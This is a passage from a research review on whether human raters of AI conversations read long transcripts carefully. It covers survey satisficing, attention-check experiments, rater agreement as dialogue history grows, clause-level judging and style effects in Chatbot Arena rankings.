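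Memory may help explain which parts of a text influence raters most. Smith and colleagues note that psychologists have found both a primacy effect, in which early information shapes a judgment more, and a recency effect, in which the latest information does. The recency effect is stronger when people judge immediately, as raters usually do.

There is also evidence for early turns. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, had people play the part of a search assistant and answer users' real questions. They then tried to predict each user's overall satisfaction from a weighted sum of ratings for the individual turns:

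overall rating = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the rating of a turn and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If three turns score 4, 3 and 1, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a predicted overall rating of 3.1, and reversing the weights gives 2.2. Predictions were better when early turns had more weight. But these dialogues had only about three assistant turns on average, and in a search the first answer often determines whether the user finds what they need.

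*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for dialogue systems, also cites research saying that early turns matter most, but its scoring doesn't reflect this. The first two turns each get a weight of 0.10, and the remaining turns share 0.80. All turns therefore count equally in a ten-turn dialogue, and in a five-turn dialogue each of the first two counts less than half as much as each later turn.

Users and third-party raters may also combine turns differently. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) found that the average quality rating of the turns had a correlation of 0.50 with third-party ratings of the whole conversation, but only 0.16 with the users' own ratings. The conversations were spoken, and the paper suggests that users may have forgotten the earlier parts, whereas third-party raters could reread a transcript. If so, a transcript should weaken any recency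 effect that comes from forgetting, provided that raters do go back. Third-party annotators also rated the individual turns, which explains part of the gap, since those ratings would naturally match third-party ratings of the whole conversation better.

### Reading early and judging late

Raters can pay most attention to the start of each response and still give more weight to later responses in a dialogue, because how much of a reply they read is separate from how much it counts in their final judgment. A rater could read the opening of every reply but base the choice mostly on the last few.

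If raters often skip the ends of replies but give later turns more weight, the influence of a fault depends on the chance that the rater reads it, multiplied by the weight of its turn. Suppose a rater has a 90% chance of reading a sentence in the first half of a reply and a 50% chance of reading one in the second half, and the last turn counts three times as much as the first. A fault in the last reply then has an influence of 2.7 in the first half and 1.5 in the second, compared with 0.9 and 0.5 in the first reply. A late turn can therefore matter more overall even though the rater often misses how it ends.

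The two findings are harder to reconcile for the transcript as a whole. Skimmers in Duggan and Payne's experiments spent less time on later pages as well as on later parts of paragraphs. If raters read transcripts the same way, they would spend the least time on the turns that count most. They may not, because they can jump straight to the end, and they have good reason to when two options differ only in the final reply. Late turns may also count for more because of their content. The end of a conversation often shows whether the user's problem was solved, and even a rater who read every turn with equal care might give that more weight.

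The existing data can't distinguish between these explanations. PreferRead and IFLLM track reading within single responses, while the dialogue studies collected ratings of whole conversations but didn't record what people read. If the patterns from short texts carry over, raters are most likely to miss faults in the later parts of replies in the middle of a long transcript, because those parts are neither at an opening nor fresh in memory.

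## Do people stop reading when survey texts get longer?

In the studies of ratings and reading so far, the longer texts often also differed from the shorter ones in subject or difficulty, so it is hard to isolate the effect of length. Survey researchers have run cleaner experiments that randomly assign people to a longer or shorter version of a text or questionnaire. They also have a theory of when people put in less effort than a question needs.

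### The theory of satisficing

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps. Respondents work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant information, form a judgment from it, and match that judgment to one of the available answers. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that some people satisfice, or settle for an acceptable answer, when doing these steps well takes a lot of effort.

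In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but less thoroughly, for example by stopping at the first relevant thing they remember. In strong satisficing, they get a rough idea of the question and go straight to an answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick lists several habits that can result, such as choosing the first acceptable option, agreeing with any statement, giving every item in a list the same rating, and answering "don't know". Similarly, a rater could always choose the response on the left, call every close pair a tie, or give the same score for accuracy, tone and helpfulness.

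According to the theory, people are more likely to satisfice when a task is harder and when they are less able or less motivated. A long transcript could therefore increase satisficing, because it is harder to keep in mind and may also reduce the rater's motivation. The theory doesn't predict how many words are too many. It is also hard to test from answers alone, because a person who agrees with every statement may be sincere.

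People can answer an online survey question without reading it. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, measured how often people do this with texts of different lengths.

### An instruction near the end of a text

The experiment was part of the November 2018 questionnaire of the German Internet Panel, whose members come from a random sample of the population and answer 20 to 25 minutes of questions every two months. Halfway through, one page had a question about how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on Germany leaving the European Union. The text above it was an instruction to leave the question unanswered and click the survey's logo in the corner instead. The logo normally does nothing, so the researchers could be confident that anyone who clicked it had read the instruction.

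Each of the 4,026 participants saw one of four versions, chosen at random. The shortest contained only the instruction. In the other three, the instruction came just before the last sentence of a text of one, two or four paragraphs.

| Version | Words* | Clicked the logo | Spent at least 300 ms per word | Average time on the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction only | 58 | 79.4% | 85.4% | 34 s |
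| One paragraph | about 118 | 64.9% | 59.7% | 50 s |
| Two paragraphs | about 182 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 66 s |
| Four paragraphs | 347 | 41.1% | 32.2% | 86 s |

*The two middle word counts are estimates based on the minimum times that Rettig and Blom set for each version.

The pass rate fell by almost half between the shortest and the longest version, and each drop was statistically significant. The longest text was only about as long as the part of this section that precedes this experiment, and far shorter than most long transcripts.

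People spent an average of 86 seconds on the longest version, which had 347 words. At Brysbaert's average speed for English, reading that many words takes about 87 seconds. German reading speeds may differ somewhat, but anyone who saw only this average would probably conclude that most people had read the text, when 59% had failed the check. The average combines people who read slowly or took a break with people who hardly read anything. Average times in a rating project can be misleading in the same way, so it helps to look at the whole distribution.

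Rettig and Blom did look at the distribution of times. As texts got longer, times rose and became more varied among people who passed, but hardly changed among people who failed.

### Did people read less, or was the instruction further away?

The instruction was always near the end, so it came later in the longer texts. If everyone read only the first 150 words of any text, they would all pass with the two shorter versions and fail with the two longer ones, even though the longer texts did not make anyone read less.

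The time that people who failed spent on the page is some evidence against this explanation. If people had read 150 words of the longest version before giving up, they should have spent longer on the page than people who failed the 58-word version. The times were about the same, so many of those who failed the longest version probably saw a large block of text and skipped nearly all of it. This evidence is only indirect, because the times also include answering the referendum question. A better test would keep the text at one length and vary the position of the instruction.

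Raters who stopped reading a long transcript partway through would miss a fault near the end. If they stop because they have a fixed amount of patience, it would help to show them the most important passage first. If the sight of a long text puts them off, it might help more to show it in parts.

Even with the shortest version, which was 58 words long, 20.6% of people failed. Only 14.6% of that group spent less than 300 milliseconds per word, so some of those who failed had enough time to read the text. They may have read the instruction and decided to answer the question anyway. Rettig and Blom cite earlier research in which a small share of respondents deliberately ignored instructions of this kind. If about a fifth of people would fail at any length, the fairest way to measure the effect of length is to divide the longest version's pass rate by the shortest version's, which gives 52%.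 On that assumption, about half of the people who would have followed the instruction if it stood alone missed it at the end of four paragraphs.

Passing the check also doesn't show that a person understood the text. Someone who glances over the page may notice the odd sentence about a logo and learn nothing about the European Union. People who have already made up their minds about EU membership can skip the four paragraphs on it and still answer sincerely, and Rettig and Blom acknowledge that their check can't separate them from people who were satisficing. The check measures only the share of people who reached one sentence and did as it asked.

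### A minimum reading time

When a survey has no hidden instruction, researchers often use a minimum reading time to identify people who didn't read. Rettig and Blom tested a minimum of 300 milliseconds per word, which other survey researchers had suggested. For the longest text, this meant at least 104 seconds on the page.

The time limit and the hidden instruction gave the same result for 82.9% of people (kappa = 0.65). Another 10.2% clicked the logo but were flagged as too fast, and 6.9% didn't click it but were not flagged. A researcher who relied on the time limit would therefore have excluded about one in six of the people who clicked the logo and kept about one in six of those who didn't.

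One likely reason the limit wrongly flagged some people is that 300 milliseconds per word is only 200 words a minute, slower than the average English reader. Highly educated people made up 43.8% of those wrongly flagged, compared with 33.2% of the whole sample, and Rettig and Blom think this is because highly educated people read faster. The people the limit missed were more likely than the whole sample to be retired (27.1% against 19.6%) or to have little education (25.3% against 15.5%).

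These errors are easy to overlook because they partly cancel out. The time limit removed attentive people with a high level of education and kept inattentive people with a low one, yet 33.1% of the remaining people were highly educated, almost the same share as before. A researcher who checked only the makeup of the sample would think the limit had treated all levels of education equally. A rating project with a similar rule could lose some of its best readers while keeping people who leave the page open and look away.

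### Does a longer questionnaire lead to worse answers?

A questionnaire's total length is more like a rater's workload in a session than the length of a transcript, because people may read each short question properly and still tire after two hundred of them.

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, randomized the order of the blocks in a web questionnaire, so the same questions came early for some people and late for others. When questions came later, people answered them faster, wrote shorter answers to open-ended questions, and gave more uniform ratings to items arranged in a grid. Practice could explain the faster answers, but it is a less convincing explanation for the shorter and more uniform ones.

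A more recent experiment found little harm from a longer questionnaire. In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) sent 4,000 randomly chosen Austrian households one of two versions of the European Social Survey in 2021. The full version had 274 questions and was expected to take 50 minutes. The shorter one left out two modules, which cut it to 182 questions and an expected 35 minutes. People answered online or on paper.

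| | Shorter version | Longer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response rate | 37.8% | 33.6% |
| Web respondents who broke off | 13% | 12% |
| Average number of skipped questions (of 121 that both versions shared) | 3.20 | 3.38 |
| Variation in each person's answers to 21 questions about values* | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between two opposed statements | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Willing to take part in further research | 58% | 57% |

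*Standard deviation divided by the mean. Lower values mean more uniform answers.

Only the difference in response rates was statistically significant. The answers to eight questions about trust in institutions were also about equally consistent with one another in both versions.

The correlation is a more informative indicator of careless answers than the variation in a person's answers. Variation falls if people choose the same option throughout but rises if they answer at random, so the two effects could cancel out in the average. The correlation is between agreeing that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish and agreeing that one would feel ashamed if a close family member were gay. People who agree with everything or answer at random would weaken the expected negative correlation, but if anything it was stronger in the longer version.

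Even so, the experiment would have missed some kinds of harm. Only the questions about values and about further research clearly come from the last part of the questionnaire, where tiredness should be greatest. The count of skipped questions covers the whole questionnaire, so an increase near the end might not show in the total. Both versions also took about ten minutes longer than expected, so the experiment compared 45 minutes with an hour. If attention fades mostly in the first half hour, the answers in both versions would suffer about equally. The invitation announced the length, so the people most put off by an hour of questions may not have taken part.

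The results for telephone interviews are mixed. Roberts, Eva and colleagues (2010), in *Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length*, randomly assigned people in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland to a 60-minute interview, a 45-minute interview or two 30-minute interviews. Everyone answered the same 46 questions about well-being, which came after 141 other questions in the 60-minute interview but after only 36 in the second 30-minute interview.

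On scales where only the two ends had labels, people in the longest interview chose the first point for 14% of the items and the last point for 19%, compared with 10% and 15% in the short one. This fits the theory that tired people choose whichever answer comes to mind most easily. But there was no difference in how often people gave the same rating to a whole set of items. People in the short interview also chose the midpoint more often (28% of the time, against 23%), the opposite of what Roberts and colleagues had predicted.

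They suggest that choosing the midpoint may not be a form of satisficing. The midpoint result may also mostly follow from the first one, because people who choose the ends of a scale more often will choose the middle less often. In that case, the main finding is that people gave more extreme answers in the long interview, which doesn't necessarily mean they answered carelessly.

The comparison also has a selection problem. For the short interview, Roberts and colleagues analyzed only people who came back for the second half hour on another occasion. Compared with people in the longest interview, they were about three years older on average, and fewer reported good health (53% versus 67%). Adjusting for such differences weakened the results but didn't eliminate all of them. People may also behave differently when an interviewer calls a second time, perhaps giving politer and more moderate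 answers.

Together, these experiments are weaker evidence of harm than Rettig and Blom's, where length had a large, direct effect. This may be partly because survey questions are short and mostly ask for opinions people already have, so adding more of them makes the session longer without making any one question much harder to read. This suggests that an hour of rating a few very long transcripts may be riskier than an hour of rating many short ones, even if the total word count is the same, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

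### Doing the same task again and again

Raters often make the same kind of judgment for hours at a time over several weeks. The nearest equivalent in survey research is a panel, whose members answer questionnaires repeatedly. In *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) followed about 2,600 members of a German online panel through six surveys, given monthly to half of them and about every three months to the rest. To measure satisficing, they randomly gave people one of two versions of the same question and measured how much the wording changed the answers. They found satisficing in every survey, but no increase or decrease over time.

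This is only moderately reassuring about raters. Most surveys took about 15 minutes, and people had weeks to recover in between. By the last survey, between 36% and 47% of each group had dropped out, possibly including those who had become most tired of the surveys.

In Rettig and Blom's experiment, new panel members had about 60% higher odds of passing the check than people who had been members for four to six years, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. Members may gradually learn that they can get through a questionnaire without reading everything. If so, learning this could take longer than Kraemer and colleagues' study, which lasted just over a year at most.

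Studies of paid workers are closer to the case of raters, but they mostly involve small tasks. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) analyzed three large sets of crowd work, in which people described images, answered questions or made yes/no checks. People who completed large numbers of tasks kept a steady level of quality, although the researchers had expected it to decline as workers tired. The quality of their first few tasks also predicted their later quality well. Since these people chose to keep going, they may be unusually resistant to boredom, and their work was not necessarily good just because its quality was steady.

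There is less evidence about labeling conversations. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024), ten employees of a technology company labeled chatbot conversations of 10 to 20 messages in two 25-minute sessions. Everyone completed more labels in the second session. The researchers attributed this to learning, but they didn't measure accuracy, so people may also have become less careful. They also say that annotators showed signs of fatigue after an hour, but report no measurement of it.

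People can enjoy repetitive work. In a voluntary survey for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, six of 11 annotators agreed that the task was repetitive, but all 11 found it enjoyable and were glad they had done it. People who liked the work may have been more willing to fill in the survey. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that raters lose motivation just because a task is repetitive.

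### How much of this applies to raters?

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that developers can use the findings of survey research to collect better training data. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) offers some direct support, citing earlier work on labeling hate speech and offensive language in which splitting the task across two screens changed the results, as did the order of the items. Raters therefore seem to be sensitive to task design, as survey respondents are, but these results don't concern text length.

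Paid raters probably read more than members of a survey panel. Developers can select them, train them and stop giving work to those who do it badly. Raters also need the text more. People can give an opinion about the European Union without reading anything on the page, but a rater who hasn't read a transcript can judge it only by how it looks. Many of the people who failed Rettig and Blom's check may have skipped the text because they didn't need it to answer.

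Other differences from the experiment probably make raters read less carefully. The longest text in the experiment takes a minute and a half to read, but two 3,000-word transcripts take 25 minutes in total. A rater paid a fixed fee per item also earns more per hour by reading less. *SurveyMan* (2014), a paper on finding errors in surveys, quotes a paid respondent who says that when the pay is very low, "I will go as fast as I can", while making sure to pass the attention checks. Such a person can respond to monitoring by passing the checks without reading the rest.

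Raters may also learn which answers save them work. *Annotation Sensitivity* mentions studies in which survey respondents gave false answers to shorten the questionnaire, and Kraemer and colleagues describe panel members who learned which answers would lead to follow-up questions. If a rating tool asks for a written explanation only when the rater reports a strong preference, some raters will probably start reporting slight preferences instead. They would be more tempted to do this with long transcripts, because writing a convincing explanation would take more reading.

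Selecting raters carefully probably helps, but it may not remove the effect of length. In Rettig and Blom's experiment, the odds of passing were about twice as high for highly educated people as for people with little education, and about 40% higher for women than for men. But they found no consistent sign that longer texts affected some groups more than others. Their sample was too small to rule out modest differences, and it didn't include trained raters as a group. If the same pattern holds for raters, a project that hires better readers will start with more attentive raters, but their attention will still decline as the transcripts get longer.

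## Do raters agree less as the dialogue gets longer?

Rettig and Blom could measure the effect of length because everyone in their experiment got a version of the same page. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) did something similar with dialogues in *Context Does Matter*, where crowd workers judged the same 40 responses with none, some or nearly all of the earlier conversation shown.

The responses came from ReDial, which Müller and colleagues also used. In each ReDial conversation, one person asks for a film recommendation and another makes suggestions. Workers saw the response alone, with the previous three messages, or with the previous seven, which Siro and colleagues treat as the full history. Three workers judged each response in each condition.

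The raters judged either relevance or usefulness. Those judging relevance said whether the suggested film fitted what the user had asked for. Those judging usefulness rated how much the response helped the user on a three-point scale. They also saw the user's next message, because a film can fit a request and still not appeal to the person who made it.

| Earlier messages shown | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
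| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Agreement on relevance rose with every addition. Agreement on usefulness was highest with three messages and lowest with seven.

### Why more history helped one label and hurt the other

Siro and colleagues think relevance improved because users in these dialogues usually say what they want at the start. If a user asks for "something else like that", a worker who sees only this message can't know whether the suggested film fits. Workers without history called more responses relevant than workers with history did, apparently because they had no evidence that the responses were irrelevant. Siro and colleagues call this a positivity bias.

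When a rater compares two responses, both would get the benefit of the doubt, so the bias might not favor either. But the rater would still have lost the information needed to tell them apart, and would have to choose on some other basis.

The user's next message is direct feedback on usefulness, which probably explains why workers agreed fairly well on it without any history. More history can contradict that feedback. In an example from Siro and colleagues, a recommender suggests a film the user has already mentioned, and the user says they will watch it. A worker who sees only the end of the exchange will call the suggestion useful, but one who has read the earlier messages has to decide whether the repetition matters, and workers disagreed about that.

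If this explanation is right, the history revealed a real ambiguity that the other workers couldn't see, so the lower kappa doesn't mean that the judgments got worse. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they can't say which amount of history produced the most accurate labels.

The labels also changed a great deal. For relevance, the labels given with no history and with seven messages matched 61% of the time. For usefulness they matched 15% of the time, while random choices among three equally common labels would match 33% of the time. Yet workers within each condition agreed reasonably well (kappas of 0.64 and 0.56). If each response has one correct label, at least one of the two groups must have mislabeled at least 42% of the responses, and these errors can't be detected from either kappa.

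The kappas are also imprecise. With 40 responses and evenly used labels, a kappa of about 0.6 from one pair of raters has a standard error of roughly 0.13. Averaging over the pairs among three raters reduces this somewhat, but a difference of 0.12 or 0.17 could still be partly luck. Siro and colleagues tested whether each kappa was above chance level, which is much easier to show than a difference between two kappas. An experiment with two raters and a different set of responses in each condition would need about 900 responses per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10.

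Tiredness probably doesn't explain these results, because the dialogues were short. They had 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each, or roughly 150 words in total. Seven messages take about 25 seconds to read, only 14 seconds more than three. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how extra information affects raters, but it provides almost none on how they respond to more text than they are willing to read.

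Other studies that varied the context around the same items also got mixed results. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), workers rated the emotion in utterances presented either in their original order or shuffled. They disagreed slightly more when the utterances were in order (1.14 against 1.07 on a measure of disagreement about how positive the emotion was). The paper cites earlier work by Joseph and colleagues, who found that too little context makes labels noisy, while too much can outweigh the item itself and lower agreement. But *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people put links in social media posts, found that showing workers part of the surrounding thread made their labels more accurate, though the labeling took longer.

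### One sentence instead of the whole history

Raters may not need the full history if most of its benefit comes from knowing what the user wants. In a second phase, Siro and colleagues again withheld the dialogue history, but gave workers one of three substitutes. The simplest was the first message in which the user stated a preference, which software found by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". The other two were a statement of the user's goal and a summary of the dialogue, both written by GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

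Siro (2025), in *Rethinking the Human-Centered Evaluation of Conversational Systems*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, also shows how often the relevance labels matched those given with seven messages:

| Shown with the response | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness | Same relevance label as with seven messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 | 60.7% |
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 | 69.5% |
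| Machine-written goal | 0.51 | 0.53 | 57.5% |
| Machine-written summary | 0.60 | 0.63 | 61.5% |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 | 68.3% |

The user's first request produced higher agreement on both questions than the seven messages did. It also produced relevance labels about as close to the full-history labels as three earlier messages did.

The results support the thesis's conclusion that summaries can effectively replace the full history, with comparable agreement, for usefulness but not for relevance. For usefulness, kappa was 0.63 with summaries and 0.56 with seven messages. For relevance, it was 0.60 with summaries and 0.70 with seven messages, and the summary-based labels matched the full-history ones hardly more often than when workers saw no history. Siro and colleagues had to replace 15 summaries that left out more than a third of the films in the dialogue, and workers complained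 that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. The model that wrote the summaries may be partly responsible, and a current one would probably do better.

Even a good summary can cause every rater to miss the same assistant mistake, which kappa can't detect. Agreement can also be misleading when raters see the first request. When rating usefulness, workers who saw it agreed more than those who saw the summary (0.71 against 0.63), but their labels less often matched the ones given with three messages (47% against 53%). Siro and colleagues acknowledge that these workers may not always have agreed on the most accurate label.

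The first request probably also works better as context for film recommendations than for most conversations. Users in ReDial tend to keep one preference throughout, and Siro and colleagues recommend machine-written context where preferences shift. In Ramnath and colleagues' data, users switched purpose on most turns. By the fortieth message of a coding session, the first request may be irrelevant or misleading, for example if the user has since asked for a different programming language.

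Siro and colleagues say that the substitutes took workers less time than the full history, but they give no times. Workers got $0.40 per task and earned an average of $14 an hour, which implies about 1 minute 43 seconds per task. Reading seven messages would take around a quarter of that. With a 3,000-word history, reading would take up most of the task, so a good substitute would save much more time, but it would also have to omit more of the dialogue.

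### Judging a long text in pieces

Raters can also read the whole text but judge it in small parts. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied this in *LONGEVAL* for summaries of at least 150 words. They reviewed 162 papers on such summaries and found that only 44 included human evaluation. Of those, 37 had people judge the whole summary at once, and only 12 reported how well the raters agreed.

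In their own study, three freelancers with relevant professional experience checked each of 120 summaries for claims that the original text didn't support. The summaries were a little over 200 words long, but the originals were science fiction stories of about 5,200 words and biomedical articles of about 3,100. The task is therefore much closer to reading a long transcript than judging a response in ReDial is.

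One set of raters gave each summary a single score. Another set marked each clause as supported or not, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation among the three raters' scores, on a 100-point scale.

| | Whole summary at once | Clause by clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
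| Biomedical articles, with less copied wording | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Krishna and colleagues take the smaller spread of clause-by-clause scores as higher agreement, but averaging many small judgments reduces the spread even if the judgments are random. If a summary has 25 clauses and each rater judges every clause by tossing a coin, the scores will cluster around 50 with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is less than the average standard deviation for whole-summary scores. A fairer comparison would check how well each method's scores separate good summaries from bad ones.

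Some evidence suggests that raters agree less as the dialogue gets longer. Clause-by-clause scores ranked the summarization systems in the same order as whole-summary scores, and gave more precise estimates of how well automatic measures match human scores. In a separate test, the researchers altered 50 clauses to make them false and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters classified 93% correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

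Judging fewer clauses would reduce the workload, so Krishna and colleagues also calculated what would happen if raters judged only a random half of them. The resulting ranking of the summaries was close to the ranking based on all the clauses, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means the rankings are identical). The standard deviation among raters rose by 30% to 40% but stayed below the average for whole-summary scores. With fewer than a third of the clauses, however, the biomedical scores varied more than whole-summary scores did.

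Giving each rater a different random half worked better than giving everyone the same one. Together, different halves cover more of the text than a shared sample, like the blocks of turns that Tavakoli and colleagues assigned.

Krishna and colleagues warn that judging only some of a summary's clauses may not work when the summary has very few errors, because the sample can miss them. Reading only a sample of a dialogue's turns can miss a single fault in the same way. They considered this a minor problem in 2023 because systems then made plenty of errors, but current models make fewer.

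Raters who judge only half the clauses still need to know the original, so their reading isn't halved. Almost all the freelancers who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the original in full, and one had tried skimming first but found reading everything easier. Highlighting the passages most relevant to each clause didn't help overall. Accuracy was 92% with highlights chosen by software and 93% without. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.64 with highlights and 0.71 without. The highlights saved time only at the start, when raters took a median of 85 seconds per clause with them and 116 without. Over all clauses, the median without highlights was 41 seconds.

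Most of the effort of judging a long text thus seems to go into reading it once, and later questions about it take little extra work. Asking several specific questions about each long transcript may therefore be more efficient than asking a single question about many. The freelancers' pay may have helped, though, because Krishna and colleagues paid them for the time they actually took. Unlike raters on a fixed fee, they lost nothing by reading a 5,200-word story to the end.

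In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) found a much larger difference between local and cumulative judgments in conversations with Amazon's voice assistant. Some annotators rated each response on its own merits, with the full conversation available. Their ratings correlated at 0.94 with one another and at 0.76 with the users' own ratings. When annotators instead rated the quality of the conversation so far at every turn, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.36.

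Bodigutla and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of keeping track of the conversation. That may be part of it, but annotators who remember everything can still disagree about how much an early failure should count five turns later. The two methods also covered different turns, and the scale for single responses was worded very concretely, from failing to understand the user's goal to satisfying it completely. Most of the conversations were probably short, since six of the eight types of task needed only one turn. Even so, a gap this large suggests that combining turns into one verdict can cause more disagreement than judging the turns individually.

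Choosing between two conversations still requires combining the ratings of their parts. Krishna and colleagues gave every clause the same weight. Under that rule, a medical conversation with 40 claims, one of which is a dangerous dose, scores 97.5 out of 100 and would beat a conversation of the same length with two wrong dates. Rating the parts separately means that whoever chooses the formula, rather than the raters, has to settle the hardest disagreement, which is how much each error matters.

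### Comparing short items with long ones

Few experiments show raters different amounts of the same text, so most of the evidence compares agreement on short items with agreement on different, longer ones.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-question conversations. People who compared two models' answers chose the same winner about four times in five, excluding ties, and agreed about as often on the second question as on the first. This is slight evidence that agreement holds up as dialogue gets longer, but two questions are too few to show what happens in long transcripts.

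In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) asked trained annotators to judge whether machine-written texts were understandable and whether a given source supported them. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was lowest for news summaries, which the researchers suggest may be because the summaries were much longer than the other texts. Once the annotators had experience, they took 264 seconds per summary, compared with 73 for an answer in a conversation.

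Their other figures make the effect of length less clear. The table compares the summaries with one of the two sets of conversational answers.

| | News summaries | Conversational answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understandable: raw agreement | 80% | 96% |
| Understandable: alpha | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Understandable: alpha with experts | −0.04 | 0.54 |
| Supported by the source: raw agreement | 89% | 89% |
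| Supported by the source: alpha | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Supported by the source: alpha with experts | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Annotators agreed less about whether the summaries were understandable than about whether the shorter answers were. They agreed equally often about whether the source supported each kind of text. Alpha for support was still lower for the summaries, probably because most of them were supported, so annotators would have agreed more often by chance. Their judgments of support also matched the experts' better for the summaries. The comparison with experts therefore suggests that length improved judgments of support, although alpha alone would suggest the opposite.

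### What else differs when a conversation is long

Long and short conversations tend to differ in subject. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three outside annotators rated emotional conversations, whose messages averaged 14 tokens, and informative ones, whose messages averaged 19. Agreement on preferences was lower for the informative conversations (alpha of 0.11, versus 0.20 for the emotional ones), but agreement on ratings of consistency was higher (0.24 versus 0.15). The subject and what the annotators were asked to rate probably matter more here than five extra tokens per message.

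Agreement can also vary widely when length hardly changes. For ReDial dialogues, Siro and colleagues got a kappa of 0.70 when workers judged whether one suggestion fitted the request. Müller and colleagues got an alpha of 0.28 when workers rated the accuracy of the recommendations in a whole dialogue on a five-point scale. Kappa and alpha aren't directly comparable, but the choice of measure alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

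Müller and colleagues don't break their results down by dialogue length, but they found that the reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Many of the 18 ratings also rose and fell together. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a halo effect, in which a general impression of the dialogue influences every specific rating. Asking many questions per transcript may therefore add little information, because raters may answer all of them from one impression.

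Long conversations may also be harder or easier to judge for reasons unrelated to how well raters read them. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of pairs with a clear winner and 60% of close pairs, regardless of transcript length. If 70% of short pairs but only 40% of long pairs have a clear winner, the raters will agree on 81% of short pairs and 72% of long ones. Agreement would drop by nine percentage points even though they read every transcript equally well.

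The bias can go the other way too. Some conversations are long because the assistant kept failing and the user kept correcting it, which makes the worse conversation easy to spot. When two models each hold their own conversation with a user, the transcripts also differ more with every turn, and a modest difference in ability has more chances to show. Agreement could then stay level as transcripts get longer, because the growing differences make up for less careful reading.

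Agreement also depends on which models are being compared. If a project mostly uses its longest conversations to compare its two best models, the long pairs will be close in quality, and raters will disagree about them more. Researchers can adjust for subject, task and model, but not easily for how close a pair is, because closeness is usually measured by how much raters disagree.

A dataset like *InterMT* would allow a better comparison than most because its annotators compared responses at every turn, as well as judging the conversation overall. About 42% of its 52,600 question-and-answer instances have five or more turns. Researchers could track agreement from turn to turn within a conversation, which would hold the general subject constant, but later requests could still be harder or easier to judge than earlier ones.

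Showing different amounts of the same dialogue to randomly chosen raters avoids these problems, because the subject, difficulty and responses stay the same. In the WMT translation campaigns, by contrast, the articles and systems changed along with the rating screen.

Removing earlier messages also removes information, which weakens the design. This hardly matters in a 150-word dialogue, which nobody is likely to skim. In a 6,000-word transcript, the earlier messages could inform raters but also discourage them from reading, and the experiment would show only the net effect. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping everything relevant to the judgment and adding irrelevant exchanges, such as an earlier, unrelated request. If raters then chose the better response less often, the extra text would be the cause. To measure this, researchers would need pairs with a known better response,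 because PreferRead showed that raters who read more don't necessarily agree more.

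## Do longer transcripts push raters toward tone, formatting and length?

A rater who has skipped part of a long transcript still has to pick a winner, and can judge tone, formatting and length without reading closely. Plenty of evidence suggests that these surface cues sway raters. There is also a plausible psychological argument that they sway raters more when there is more to read, but very little data supports it.

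### How to estimate the effect of style

Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. On this public website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind the site added style to it:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style difference)

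The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between A's probability of winning and its probability of losing, so zero means an even chance. The fit estimates γ and the two models' strengths together. If longer answers win more often than expected from those strengths, the estimated γ for length is positive.

LMSYS measured the length difference relative to the total length of both answers. On this measure, the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is 17 times as large as the difference between 500 and 520. The group did the same for the number of lists, headers and bold passages, and estimated the coefficients in three ways:

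| | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold passages | – | 0.056 | 0.019 |

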